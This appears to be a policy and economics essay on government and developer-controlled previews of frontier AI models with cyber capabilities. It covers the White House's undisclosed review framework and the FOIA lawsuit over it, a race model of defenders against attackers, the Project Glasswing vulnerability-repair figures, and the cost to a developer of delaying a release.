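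According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. This definition excludes open-weight models, and the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. The next day, Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal (*SCOOP*, 2026) that officials had told the industry they might extend the framework to open-weight models.

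This definition differs from the one in the order, which depends only on advanced cyber capabilities. "National security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. Axios' sources said the framework does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A developer might therefore not know whether its next model would count without asking.

Limiting the framework to "state-of-the-art" models could also put the strongest developers at a disadvantage. Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside it. Suppose a leading developer finishes a model on 1 March, spends 30 days in government review and 13 days with partners, and starts general sales on 13 April. A competitor whose slightly weaker model does not count as state-of-the-art could finish on 20 March and start selling the same day. The leader would lose its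 head start with customers for whom the weaker model is good enough.

During the 30 days, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used it. These precautions make theft less likely. But developers use their own models to write code and run experiments, so strict limits could slow work on the next model. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. Testing a near-final model gives more accurate results, but submitting it late means the review overlaps less with the developer's other work.

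The framework's rules for choosing partners are even less clear. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported uncertainty about which partners would get early access and whether any foreign governments would qualify. The British government did not respond to the outlet's questions, and the European Union declined to comment. A list limited to American companies would remove some of the customers who might pay during a preview, because Anthropic had by then extended its own preview programme to organisations in more than 15 countries. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported widespread confusion about the partner programme and described a place in it as possibly one of the most sought-after things in corporate America.

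### The lawsuit over the framework

The order requires the benchmark to be classified, but not the framework. A White House official defended the decision not to publish the framework by saying that its unclassified status did not mean the government would "broadcast" it "to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). It also asked which companies were participating and what legal authority the framework rested on. In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), it argued that the records would be valuable only for a matter of weeks, because new models were already going through the review.

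The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of record. On 30 October the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index the government must provide in such cases, which lists each withheld record without revealing its contents. One entry is a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

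The government cited FOIA's exemptions for classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged discussions inside the government as grounds for withholding that document. The classification claim is surprising because the White House official had defended the secrecy in August by talking about unclassified material. Officials may have classified part of the framework later, or the White House official may have spoken imprecisely. The exemption for internal discussions also seems to fit poorly, because officials had gone through the framework with the companies it covers, although the document in the index may differ from the one they showed at the meeting.

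More than two dozen organisations also asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). They included conservative groups such as Americans for Prosperity and consumer groups such as Public Citizen, which often disagree about regulation. In their letter, they argued that secrecy would reduce public trust in the government and that more open discussion would help the United States stay ahead of China (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They also worried that secrecy would entrench the largest developers, because the White House had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions.

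### The testing centre since August

The civilian office that began the testing agreements has lost influence over the same period. It has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the office had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

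Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. The sources were anonymous and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so it is hard to know how much the reporting line has changed the centre's work.

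Outsiders have little way to check whether a restriction is justified, because the benchmark is classified and the centre does not publish its test results. The main public evidence about a new model's cyber abilities therefore comes from the company selling it. Businesses that cannot buy the model, and competitors waiting for approval, have no official result to compare with that evidence.

Intelligence and defence officials have gained influence. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026) and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that these appointments reflect a view of model safety as a national security matter that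 calls for executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks this view overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

In September, Trump had also asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety accord. Officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) on 3 December to set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to aim to set up an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The White House's list of commitments included no rules about who gets a new model first, so the order and the unpublished framework still govern that question, along with any other powers the government chooses to use.

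### Who should choose the first customers?

In the order, the White House argues for early access on the grounds that the best and most secure technology should reach the country's defenders quickly. Officials have some advantages over a developer in deciding who those defenders are. They have secret intelligence about which systems foreign attackers are targeting, and they can check whether an applicant has ties to a hostile government. They also have no reason to favour customers who will later buy more of the developer's products.

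However, a developer can find important defenders without a government list. Anthropic's first named partners were mostly large technology and security companies, but in June, with the same commercial incentives, it added organisations in power, water and healthcare. Comparing the flaws that each kind of partner found and fixed would be a good test, but neither the government nor the developers have published enough to do this.

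Government selection also lets an administration use early access to a strong model to reward its supporters or put pressure on its critics. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the government has not published its criteria, so a rejected applicant would find it very hard to tell whether officials had treated it fairly. If officials wrongly exclude a customer, the developer loses the sale, while the officials lose nothing.

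OpenAI seems to want the government to test models without approving each buyer. It objected to making the GPT-5.6 arrangement the long-term default, and by August it had asked policymakers to give the testing centre more money and support. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have promoted independent firms that evaluate their companies' safety practices. The Associated Press notes that the companies can limit these firms' access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn questioned what role would be left for government testing if the largest companies are also setting up their own evaluations.

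Publishing the criteria for partners would fix part of the problem with little risk to security. The government has a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because developers could otherwise train a model to score just below the threshold, but that reason does not apply to the rules for partners. The government could publish which kinds of organisation qualify, what security checks they must pass and how to apply, without helping attackers use the model. It could keep partners' names confidential where publicity would make them targets.

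The partner stage has no time limit, and a cap on the total delay would fix that. The cap would have to count from the day the developer submits a model, because the order sets no deadline for the NSA director's decision. With a 60-day cap, for example, a 30-day government review would leave at most 30 days for trusted partners. Developers could then estimate the maximum cost of government involvement before committing money to training.

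A 60-day cap might not leave enough time if testers found a serious danger near the end. The government could allow an extension when officials give the developer specific written reasons, which would also discourage routine delays. The cap would limit only the government's part of the process, so developers could still hold models back for as long as they liked. OpenAI held GPT-6 Astra back on its own initiative. The cap would also have to cover directives like the one of 12 June. Otherwise, the government could order a model switched off the day after it launched.

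## How long must a restricted preview last to protect anyone?

Developers justify most previews as a head start for defenders. A preview protects few people if it ends before defenders finish their repairs. Once attackers have a substitute for the model, extending the preview mostly keeps out paying customers.

Project Glasswing suggests that repairs take much longer than the 63 days Anthropic waited before releasing Fable 5. The model found flaws quickly, but people had to check them, write fixes and persuade users to install them, and a longer preview does little to speed up that work.

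### A race between defenders and attackers

Commey treats a preview as a race between a defender, who has to turn early access into working protection, and a well-funded attacker, who tries to obtain an adequate substitute, for example by stealing the weights, distilling the model or using a foreign one. The preview gives the defender a head start only if the defender finishes before the attacker succeeds and before the developer releases the model publicly.

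The model has three quantities. Defenders finish at a rate of μ (mu) per year, attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of λ (lambda) per year, and the preview lasts τ (tau) years. The probability that a defender finishes first is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part, μ/(μ + λ), is the defender's chance of beating the attacker if the preview never ends. The second part is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the preview ends. The constant e is about 2.718.

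As an illustration, Commey uses rates of 2.5 a year for defenders and 0.95 for attackers, so a defender takes about five months on average and an attacker just over a year. Commey also gives a counterexample with rates of 0.5 and 4, where a defender takes two years on average and an attacker three months. The table applies the formula to both cases.

| Length of preview | Defenders 2.5, attackers 0.95 | Defenders 0.5, attackers 4 |
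|---|---|---|
| 13 days (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 8% | 2% |
| 30 days (the government's access period under the June order) | 18% | 3% |
| 63 days (Claude Mythos Preview) | 33% | 6% |
| 90 days | 42% | 7% |
| One year | 70% | 11% |
| No time limit | 72% | 11% |

In the first case, the chance rises quickly and then levels off, gaining 42 percentage points in the first 90 days and only 28 more in the following nine months. In the second case, even an endless preview would fail about eight times out of nine, because attackers usually get a substitute long before defenders finish.

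Faster repairs help more than a longer preview. At the first pair of rates, doubling the preview from 63 days to 126 would raise defenders' chance from 33% to 50%. If defenders instead worked twice as fast and the preview stayed at 63 days, their chance would rise to 54%, and the developer would lose no extra sales. A longer preview helps less because it also gives attackers more time.

These percentages depend on rates that Commey chose for illustration. The formula also assumes that both rates stay constant and that the two sides' progress is independent, so it can't represent a sudden leak that helps everyone at once. It follows a single typical defender and leaves out faulty fixes and leaks by the partners, which would make a preview less useful. But it also ignores defenders outside the preview who get a substitute before the public release, which understates the protection.

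Anthropic forecast that rivals would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. As a rough check on the attackers' rate, if attackers took equally long on average, their rate would be between 1 and 2 a year. Raising the rate from 0.95 to 2 lowers the defender's chance only from 33% to 30% in a 63-day preview, but from 70% to 55% in a one-year preview. So in a short preview, the defenders' speed matters more than the attackers'.

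The 63-day row probably understates the protection Anthropic offered. The formula assumes that a public release gives attackers the model's full abilities, but the cyber blocks on Fable 5 were meant to prevent that. Defenders with the unblocked model kept their advantage for as long as the blocks held and no rival caught up, which is closer to a preview with no time limit.

### Comparing four release policies

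A preview can also do good or harm in ways that the race leaves out. Commey therefore compares four policies by their effect on society as a whole:

- Controlled access: the developer hosts the model or limits who can use it.
- Defenders first: selected defenders use the model for a period, and then the developer publishes the weights with safeguards.
- Safeguarded open weights: the developer publishes the weights immediately, with default safeguards that skilled users can remove.
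- Minimally restricted open weights: the developer publishes the weights immediately with few safeguards.

For each policy, Commey calculates welfare as W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I. Here b is the yearly benefit from sources such as competition and privacy, and H is the expected yearly harm, which grows at an increasing rate as attackers' lead over defenders widens. The discount rate ρ makes later years count for less, and I is a one-time loss, mainly from public weights that nobody can recall.

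At the illustrative values, the defenders-first policy scores best, at −1.067, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. The units are arbitrary, so only the differences matter. The best preview lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating that as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed. In the race formula, the last 0.72 years add only about two percentage points to the defender's chance of winning. The rest of the benefit from waiting that long probably comes from postponing other harms, such as misuse by casual attackers.

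Restriction can also leave ordinary defenders worse off than the attackers it is meant to stop. In Commey's example, defenders without early access obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.70 a year, more slowly than well-funded attackers. After a year, 61% of those attackers would have a substitute, but only 50% of the defenders. An immediate public release would then help the defenders more, if the model were equally useful to both groups. But with rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, a release would add about 3.7 times as much ability to the attackers as to the defenders. Casual attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model, would also gain.

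Commey then repeated the comparison with 2,048 sets of values for thirteen inputs, spreading the values evenly across a range for each input. Safeguarded open weights were the best policy in 43.6% of the sets, defenders first in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

The 43.6% share for safeguarded open weights is not the probability that they are the right choice, because the calculation counts every set equally, although some are much more realistic than others, and nobody has measured most of the inputs. The shares also depend on the ranges that Commey picked. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of sets with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Of the 642 sets where defenders first came out best, 118 were nearly ties.

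The comparison is more useful for showing which facts would change the answer, such as how common casual misuse is. Controlled access won in only 2.5% of the sets with the least casual misuse and in 38.2% of those with the most. A developer that wants to justify a long restriction should therefore estimate how many people would misuse the model only if it were easy to get. Its own preference is a poor guide because, as Commey notes, a developer can profit from restricting access even when that doesn't improve security.

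### What Project Glasswing found

Glasswing is the best available evidence of how fast defenders can work. By 22 May, 45 days after the launch, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, an internet services company, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

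Mozilla is an exception in reporting how many flaws it fixed. Anthropic did not publish the share of the 10,000 flaws that partners had confirmed or repaired, partly because details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. The figure therefore counts the problems the model reported in partners' code and gives little indication of how much safer that code became.

Anthropic published more about a separate project, in which it used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source programs. Outside security firms check many of the results before Anthropic reports flaws to the maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after the code. The next table compares Anthropic's May figures with those on its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic (2026)) for 2 November.

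| Stage | 22 May, high and critical severity only | 2 November, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 75 | 629 |

The two columns cover different kinds of flaw, so they do not show how much the total grew. In both, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight to one in seven of the flaws reported to them. The May reviewers rated only 1,094 of the 1,587 real flaws as high or critical, so they confirmed fewer serious flaws than the third row suggests.

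According to the May update, high- or critical-severity flaws took an average of two weeks to fix. That average probably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, which would leave out the slowest cases. Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of fixes. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

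The first reason no longer explained much by November, when the programme was nearly seven months old. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted that the dashboard listed 421 fixes around the start of September, so the total rose by 208 in about ten weeks. At that pace, maintainers would need about four years to fix the remaining 4,458 reported flaws. Many of those reports are recent, though, and maintainers may reasonably decide never to fix some minor ones.

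### Disputes over the numbers

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has also compared the dashboard with Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. In November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), while the dashboard listed 629. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check its counts against the ledger. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine before publication.

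Of the 7,349 entries in the ledger, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419, together 28% of the total. Anthropic's 94.2% rate of confirmed flaws includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), so the rate is less impressive than it looks. In November, the company reduced several of its totals after finding many duplicates among the flaws it had reported.

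The models also appear to overstate the severity of the flaws. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had examined 34 of the 45 reports he received from Anthropic by early November. He found that 19 were not security flaws and six were of low severity. Curl is only one project, and Anthropic considered most of the findings it had outside firms review to be real, so other maintainers may have had better results.

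Bruce Schneier, a security expert, complained on his blog in June that almost none of the flaws had patches (fixes that users can install) and that outsiders could not check the data (Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026)). The ledger partly addresses the second complaint. Before Anthropic reveals the details of a finding, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from those details, so that outsiders can later confirm the company did not change them. Outsiders still cannot judge a flaw before Anthropic reveals it.

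### From a reported flaw to a protected computer

The security consultancy SRLabs lists the steps needed before a fix to open-source software protects anyone: maintainers accept the report, add the fix to the code and release a new version, and users then adopt that version. Anthropic's count of fixes stops at release, and the company warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

Releasing a patch can briefly increase the risk to anyone who has not installed it, because attackers can study the change to find the flaw. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that researchers at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant found at least one operation that no longer needed a person to turn a new patch into a working attack. A preview that ends on the day of the patch may therefore leave users exposed.

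Unreported flaws are a risk too, because other people may find them. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for secure remote login, have several times seen an AI tool find a flaw that a different researcher then found independently (Hackaday's *This Week In Security*, 2026). Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. In June, VulnCheck warned that attackers might find and use some of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog before the company reached them.

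The open-source figures allow a rough estimate of the defenders' rate in Commey's formula. Suppose, as a guess, that maintainers had had the 5,087 reports for three months on average by November. Fixing 12% of flaws in three months gives a rate of about 0.53 a year, close to that of the slow defenders in the counterexample. Against attackers with a rate of 0.95, a defender would have an 8% chance of finishing first in a 63-day preview and a 28% chance in a year. The real rate would be higher if many reports were minor or maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it. Counting the time users take to install the patches would lower it.

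Companies that repair their own code with paid staff are much faster. In three weeks, business customers of Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Microsoft, a Glasswing launch partner, fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its November update and more than 5,100 in 2026, compared with about 100 a month the year before. Hackaday credits AI tools for the increase, but it is impossible to tell how much came from Mythos Preview rather than from models that any customer could buy.

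Large companies can miss flaws too. A suspected Chinese espionage group was exploiting a flaw in VMware vCenter, which manages virtual servers, by early September, more than two months before Broadcom released a fix. Broadcom was also a launch partner, although it may not have used Mythos Preview on vCenter.

If the shortage is in repairs, a stronger tool for finding flaws, or more time with it, will not help partners much by itself. Anthropic seems to agree, since it said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. However, the credits in its $35 million open-source fund do not directly pay volunteers for the time they spend reviewing patches.

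### Ending a preview on milestones

A developer can end a preview on a preset date or when defenders have completed particular tasks. Commey argues for the second approach because reaching a date doesn't show that anyone is safer. Suitable milestones include tested patches, protected systems, coverage of the open-source code that other software depends on, and help for organisations that could not install fixes alone.

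Security researchers already adjust their deadlines in a similar way. By convention, they publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or around 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. Anthropic may publish earlier if the details are already public and later if the patch is unusually hard to install. A flaw that a partner found on the first day of Glasswing would have reached the 90-day limit on 6 July, 27 days after Fable 5 went on sale.

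Anthropic made a wider release conditional on stronger safeguards. Those safeguards protect people from misuse of Anthropic's own models, but they do not show whether defenders are ready for a rival's model that lacks them.

If a preview ends at a milestone that depends on volunteers, the developer cannot predict when it will start earning money from the model, and partners with exclusive access would have little reason to hurry. A badly chosen milestone, such as maintainers having fixed most known flaws, might also be impossible to reach. Anthropic's count of possible open-source flaws grew from 23,019 in May to 37,966 in November.

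A developer could avoid that by counting only the serious flaws that partners find in the first month. It could end the preview when, say, partners have installed fixes for 90% of them, and ask an outside firm to check the figure. It would also need to choose the flaws carefully. Of about 95,000 flaws added to the standard public catalogue in 2026, only around 200 were on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to have used, according to Hackaday. Nobody can predict exactly which flaws attackers will use, but those that a stranger can exploit over the internet should take priority over those that require access to the computer.

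The preview should also end early if attackers get a substitute, since further delay would then mostly hold back defenders. It should have a final date in case repairs stall. Allowing 90 days for repairs and 45 for installation gives a limit of 135 days. With Commey's first pair of rates, a defender would have about a 52% chance of finishing first in that time.

Holding back a whole model for 135 days would keep it off the market more than twice as long as Anthropic's preview did. But the milestones only need to apply to the dangerous functions. If the developer could block those reliably, as Anthropic tried to do in Fable 5, it could sell the rest of the model without waiting for the maintainers.

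## Can a developer recover the cost of a model it holds back?

A developer that holds back a whole model loses sales at the start of the model's life, when it has the fewest competitors and can charge the most. It usually can't make up for them later, because rivals largely determine when that period ends. In the worked example below, a delay of about 27 days wipes out the profit on a model that cost $2 billion. The loss can be much smaller if the developer is short of computing capacity and can use the same chips to run an older model for paying customers, which was roughly Anthropic's position in spring 2026.

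### How long a model stays ahead

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the company's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. The top model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published by The Decoder, reports that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

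Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview for nine weeks, long enough for a model with a typical lead to lose it before going on general sale. This may have happened, judging by scores on Epoch AI's index. Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI began selling on 23 April, scores 161.3. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, then 16 days after Anthropic announced it, customers could buy a model of similar overall ability. The comparison is rough because each score is uncertain by several points and the index averages many skills. Mythos Preview may have stayed ahead for much longer at finding software flaws.

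Rankings based on users' votes change quickly too. AIgazine's *AI models are losing their crown after just 35 days* reports an analysis by LMArena, a website where people compare answers from different models. The average top model kept first place for about 35 days. Most top models fell out of the top five within five months and out of the top ten in about seven.

A model that has lost first place can still sell well. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scores two points higher on Epoch AI's index, a week after Claude Opus 4.7 came out, but Anthropic's revenue continued to grow quickly. Customers also care about price and reliability, and changing supplier takes work. A much cheaper substitute probably hurts sales more than a rival with a slightly better score. Open-weight models, which are often cheap, have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, according to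 Epoch AI.

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter nonetheless came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This is partly because Anthropic replaces its models so often. It released Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Opus 4.8 six weeks later. A developer's next model can therefore end the current model's most profitable period, even if no rival's model does.

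### What a frontier model costs

Outsiders don't know what any recent frontier model cost to build. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a training run can take weeks or months, cost many millions of dollars and still fail (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026). Published estimates for single models are mostly old. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which cover only the computing used for training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million to train the base model behind R1, but that figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and later analyses questioned the company's cost claims.

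Across the whole company, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). That was 55% of its revenue, down from 201% a year earlier (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). In the third quarter alone it spent nearly $10 billion (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*, 2026), or about 59% of that quarter's $16.96 billion revenue.

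Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year is a poor measure of the cost of building models, because about $72 billion of it was an accounting charge. The charge arose because Anthropic's rising valuation made its convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) worth more.

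It is hard to divide these totals between models. Anthropic released five models to the public in the first half of 2026, so its estimated $5.93 billion of training, research and internal computing averages about $1.2 billion per model. But some of that research was for later models, and some of the work on the five models happened earlier. *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, in the technology newsletter Stratechery, suggests that Anthropic trained Fable 5 from scratch, in which case it probably cost much more than the others. The $2 billion in the example below is therefore a plausible order of magnitude, not an estimate for any real model.

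OpenAI probably did not recover the cost of GPT-5 during the four months when it was the company's main model, even though it released the model to everyone at once. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion in those months and spent $4 billion on computing to serve its users. The remaining $2 billion roughly covered staff, marketing and administration. According to *X-raying OpenAI's unit economics*, which presents the same analysis, OpenAI had probably spent more than $2 billion on research and development in just the four months before the launch.

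GPT-5 also shows how much of a short sales period a preview can take up. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025 and its successor, GPT-5.2, 126 days later, on 11 December. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within about three months, according to *Inside OpenAI's unit economics* (2026). A 63-day preview would have taken up half of GPT-5's time as OpenAI's main model. OpenAI would have lost less than half of the $6 billion, because many ChatGPT subscribers would have kept paying for the older models.

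Estimates of the share of revenue left after serving customers also differ widely. Anthropic's was about 85%. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* gives OpenAI's adjusted gross margin for 2025 as 33%, while lesbarclays's *Who Captures the Value If AI Inference Becomes Cheap?* gives the company's "compute margin" as 70%. The figures probably differ so much because they include different costs. To have $500 million left after serving costs, a developer would need sales of about $590 million at Anthropic's 85%, but about $1.5 billion at 33%.

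Revenue from a model also has to help pay for its successor, which is usually more expensive. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why this is difficult for a company that is growing quickly. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing, uses 50 to serve customers, and keeps half of its revenue after serving costs. Its sales then pay for all 100 units, including the 50 it uses for research. If it needs three times as much computing next year, it will use 150 units to serve customers. Using 150 units for research this year would take one and a half times its total computing. According to the post, such a company can lose money overall while each model earns a healthy margin. Outside investors have to make up the difference, so a delay also matters because it affects them.

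### A one-month delay

Suppose a model costs $2 billion to build. After serving costs, it earns $500 million a month until a substitute arrives at the end of month 4, then $100 million a month until a newer model replaces it at the end of month 8. The calculation does not discount later earnings.

If the developer releases the model immediately, it earns 4 × 500 + 4 × 100 = $2,400 million, a profit of $400 million.

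Now suppose the developer first runs a preview for d months, in which partners pay $50 million a month. The substitute and the replacement still arrive on the same dates. For any delay of up to four months, the profit in millions of dollars is:

50d + 500(4 − d) + 400 − 2,000 = 400 − 450d

A one-month delay turns the $400 million profit into a $50 million loss. The developer breaks even if the delay is 400/450 of a month, or about 27 days.

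Losing one month, an eighth of the model's life, costs the developer 19% of the model's earnings, because that month falls in the period when earnings are highest. Profit falls by an even larger percentage, because costs take up most of the earnings.

After the delay, the developer would still want to sell the model, since it has already spent the $2,000 million and can get $1,950 million back. But if it expected a one-month delay for its next model too, it would be planning to spend $2,000 million to earn $1,950 million, and would do better to build something cheaper or not build at all.

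The table below changes one assumption at a time and includes the lengths of two real previews, 13 days for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 days for Mythos Preview. Profits are in millions of dollars, and the 13-day and 63-day figures are rounded to the nearest $10 million.

| Assumption | 13-day preview | One-month preview | 63-day preview | Longest delay before a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | +210 | −50 | −530 | 27 days |
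| The preview earns 250 a month instead of 50 | +290 | +150 | −120 | 49 days |
| The idle chips earn 300 a month serving an older model | +340 | +250 | +90 | 81 days |
| The delay also holds back the substitute | +380 | +350 | +300 | 135 days |
| Every rival, substitute and successor is delayed equally | +420 | +450 | +500 | No limit, before the cost of waiting |

A preview could earn $250 million a month if partners valued their head start enough to pay much more for early access. That would be half of what the model earns on general sale.

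If rivals rely on distillation, delaying the release would also delay the substitute. The developer then keeps its four months of high earnings and loses a month at the end of the model's life, when it earns only $100 million. But the delay won't slow a rival that is training its own model independently, and it may not slow anyone if the preview includes a careless partner.

If a rule delayed the whole industry equally, the developer would make more than it does with no delay, because it would sell the model for as long as before and get an extra month of preview income. The $450 million does not include the cost of waiting. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reports that some of Anthropic's debt was trading at a yield of around 8.5%. At that rate, a month's interest on $2 billion would be about $14 million. The developer would also pay salaries, and perhaps rent for idle chips, in the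 extra month.

The example assumes a small profit, and a developer with a larger one could delay release longer without making a loss. According to Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, Dario Amodei has described each model as a separate business that might earn back about twice its training cost. If all the earnings in the example rose proportionally to a total of $4,000 million, the developer could wait 81 days before making a loss. A 63-day preview would still take more than three quarters of its profit. Dubach objects that the return could disappear if open-weight models caught up within six months.

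How long the developer can wait also depends on what the model earns after the substitute arrives. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, argues that established companies can keep much of their income when comparable open weights appear, because customers also pay for reliable service, familiar products and contracts they trust. After Moonshot AI released its powerful Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions because it could not meet demand. If the model in the example earned $250 million a month instead of $100 million after the substitute arrived, the developer could wait about 68 days.

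If the high earnings last only seven weeks, the median time at the top of Epoch AI's index, the developer would lose about $560 million on the model even without a delay. Developers continue to spend heavily on new models, which suggests they expect high earnings to outlast first place, or expect later models to make up for the loss.

None of these cases counts the information a developer may lose by delaying a public release. Stratechery argues that real-world use is the most powerful way for a leading developer to improve its models, because it shows which tasks they fail at. A preview with 50 partners provides much less of this information than a public release. There is no public estimate of its value, which would depend on whether customers let the developer train on their data. Anthropic has said it will not train on the Fable 5 traffic that it keeps for 30 days.

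### When chips are scarce

The $300 million a month from an older model is probably the most realistic change to the example, at least for Anthropic in April 2026. The company did not have enough computing capacity for its existing customers. *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* (2026), from the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha, reports five major outages on the company's platform in March. Some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were using up a five-hour allowance in under 90 minutes.

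The newsletter UncoverAlpha argued that the limited release of Mythos Preview was convenient for Anthropic, because the company was struggling to serve even Opus 4.6, a much cheaper model. The newsletter did not dismiss the security risks, and Anthropic may have restricted the model for security and found the decision easier because it was short of capacity. The newsletter's author disclosed owning shares in Amazon and Google, which both invest in Anthropic.

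In a shortage, the revenue a developer loses by delaying a model depends on what the same chips can earn with each model. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens, and Opus 4.8 costs $25. Suppose some chips can generate a million Opus tokens in an hour, which earns $25. If Mythos Preview needs five times as much computing per token, the same chips generate 200,000 tokens and also earn $25, so Anthropic loses no revenue by selling Opus instead. If Mythos Preview needs only twice as much, the chips generate 500,000 tokens and earn $62.50, so Anthropic loses $37.50 in revenue for every hour they spend on Opus.

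Anthropic has not published how much computing each model needs per token. A draft announcement that UncoverAlpha quotes described Mythos as "very expensive for us to serve", which suggests that it needed a lot of computing per token. If so, holding the model back in April probably cost Anthropic little.

A wide release can also slow work on the next model when computing capacity is short. When a new image feature brought ChatGPT a rush of users in March 2025, OpenAI borrowed computing capacity from its research division and delayed other features. A small preview avoids this, so faster research may make up for some of what a developer loses by delaying a wide release.

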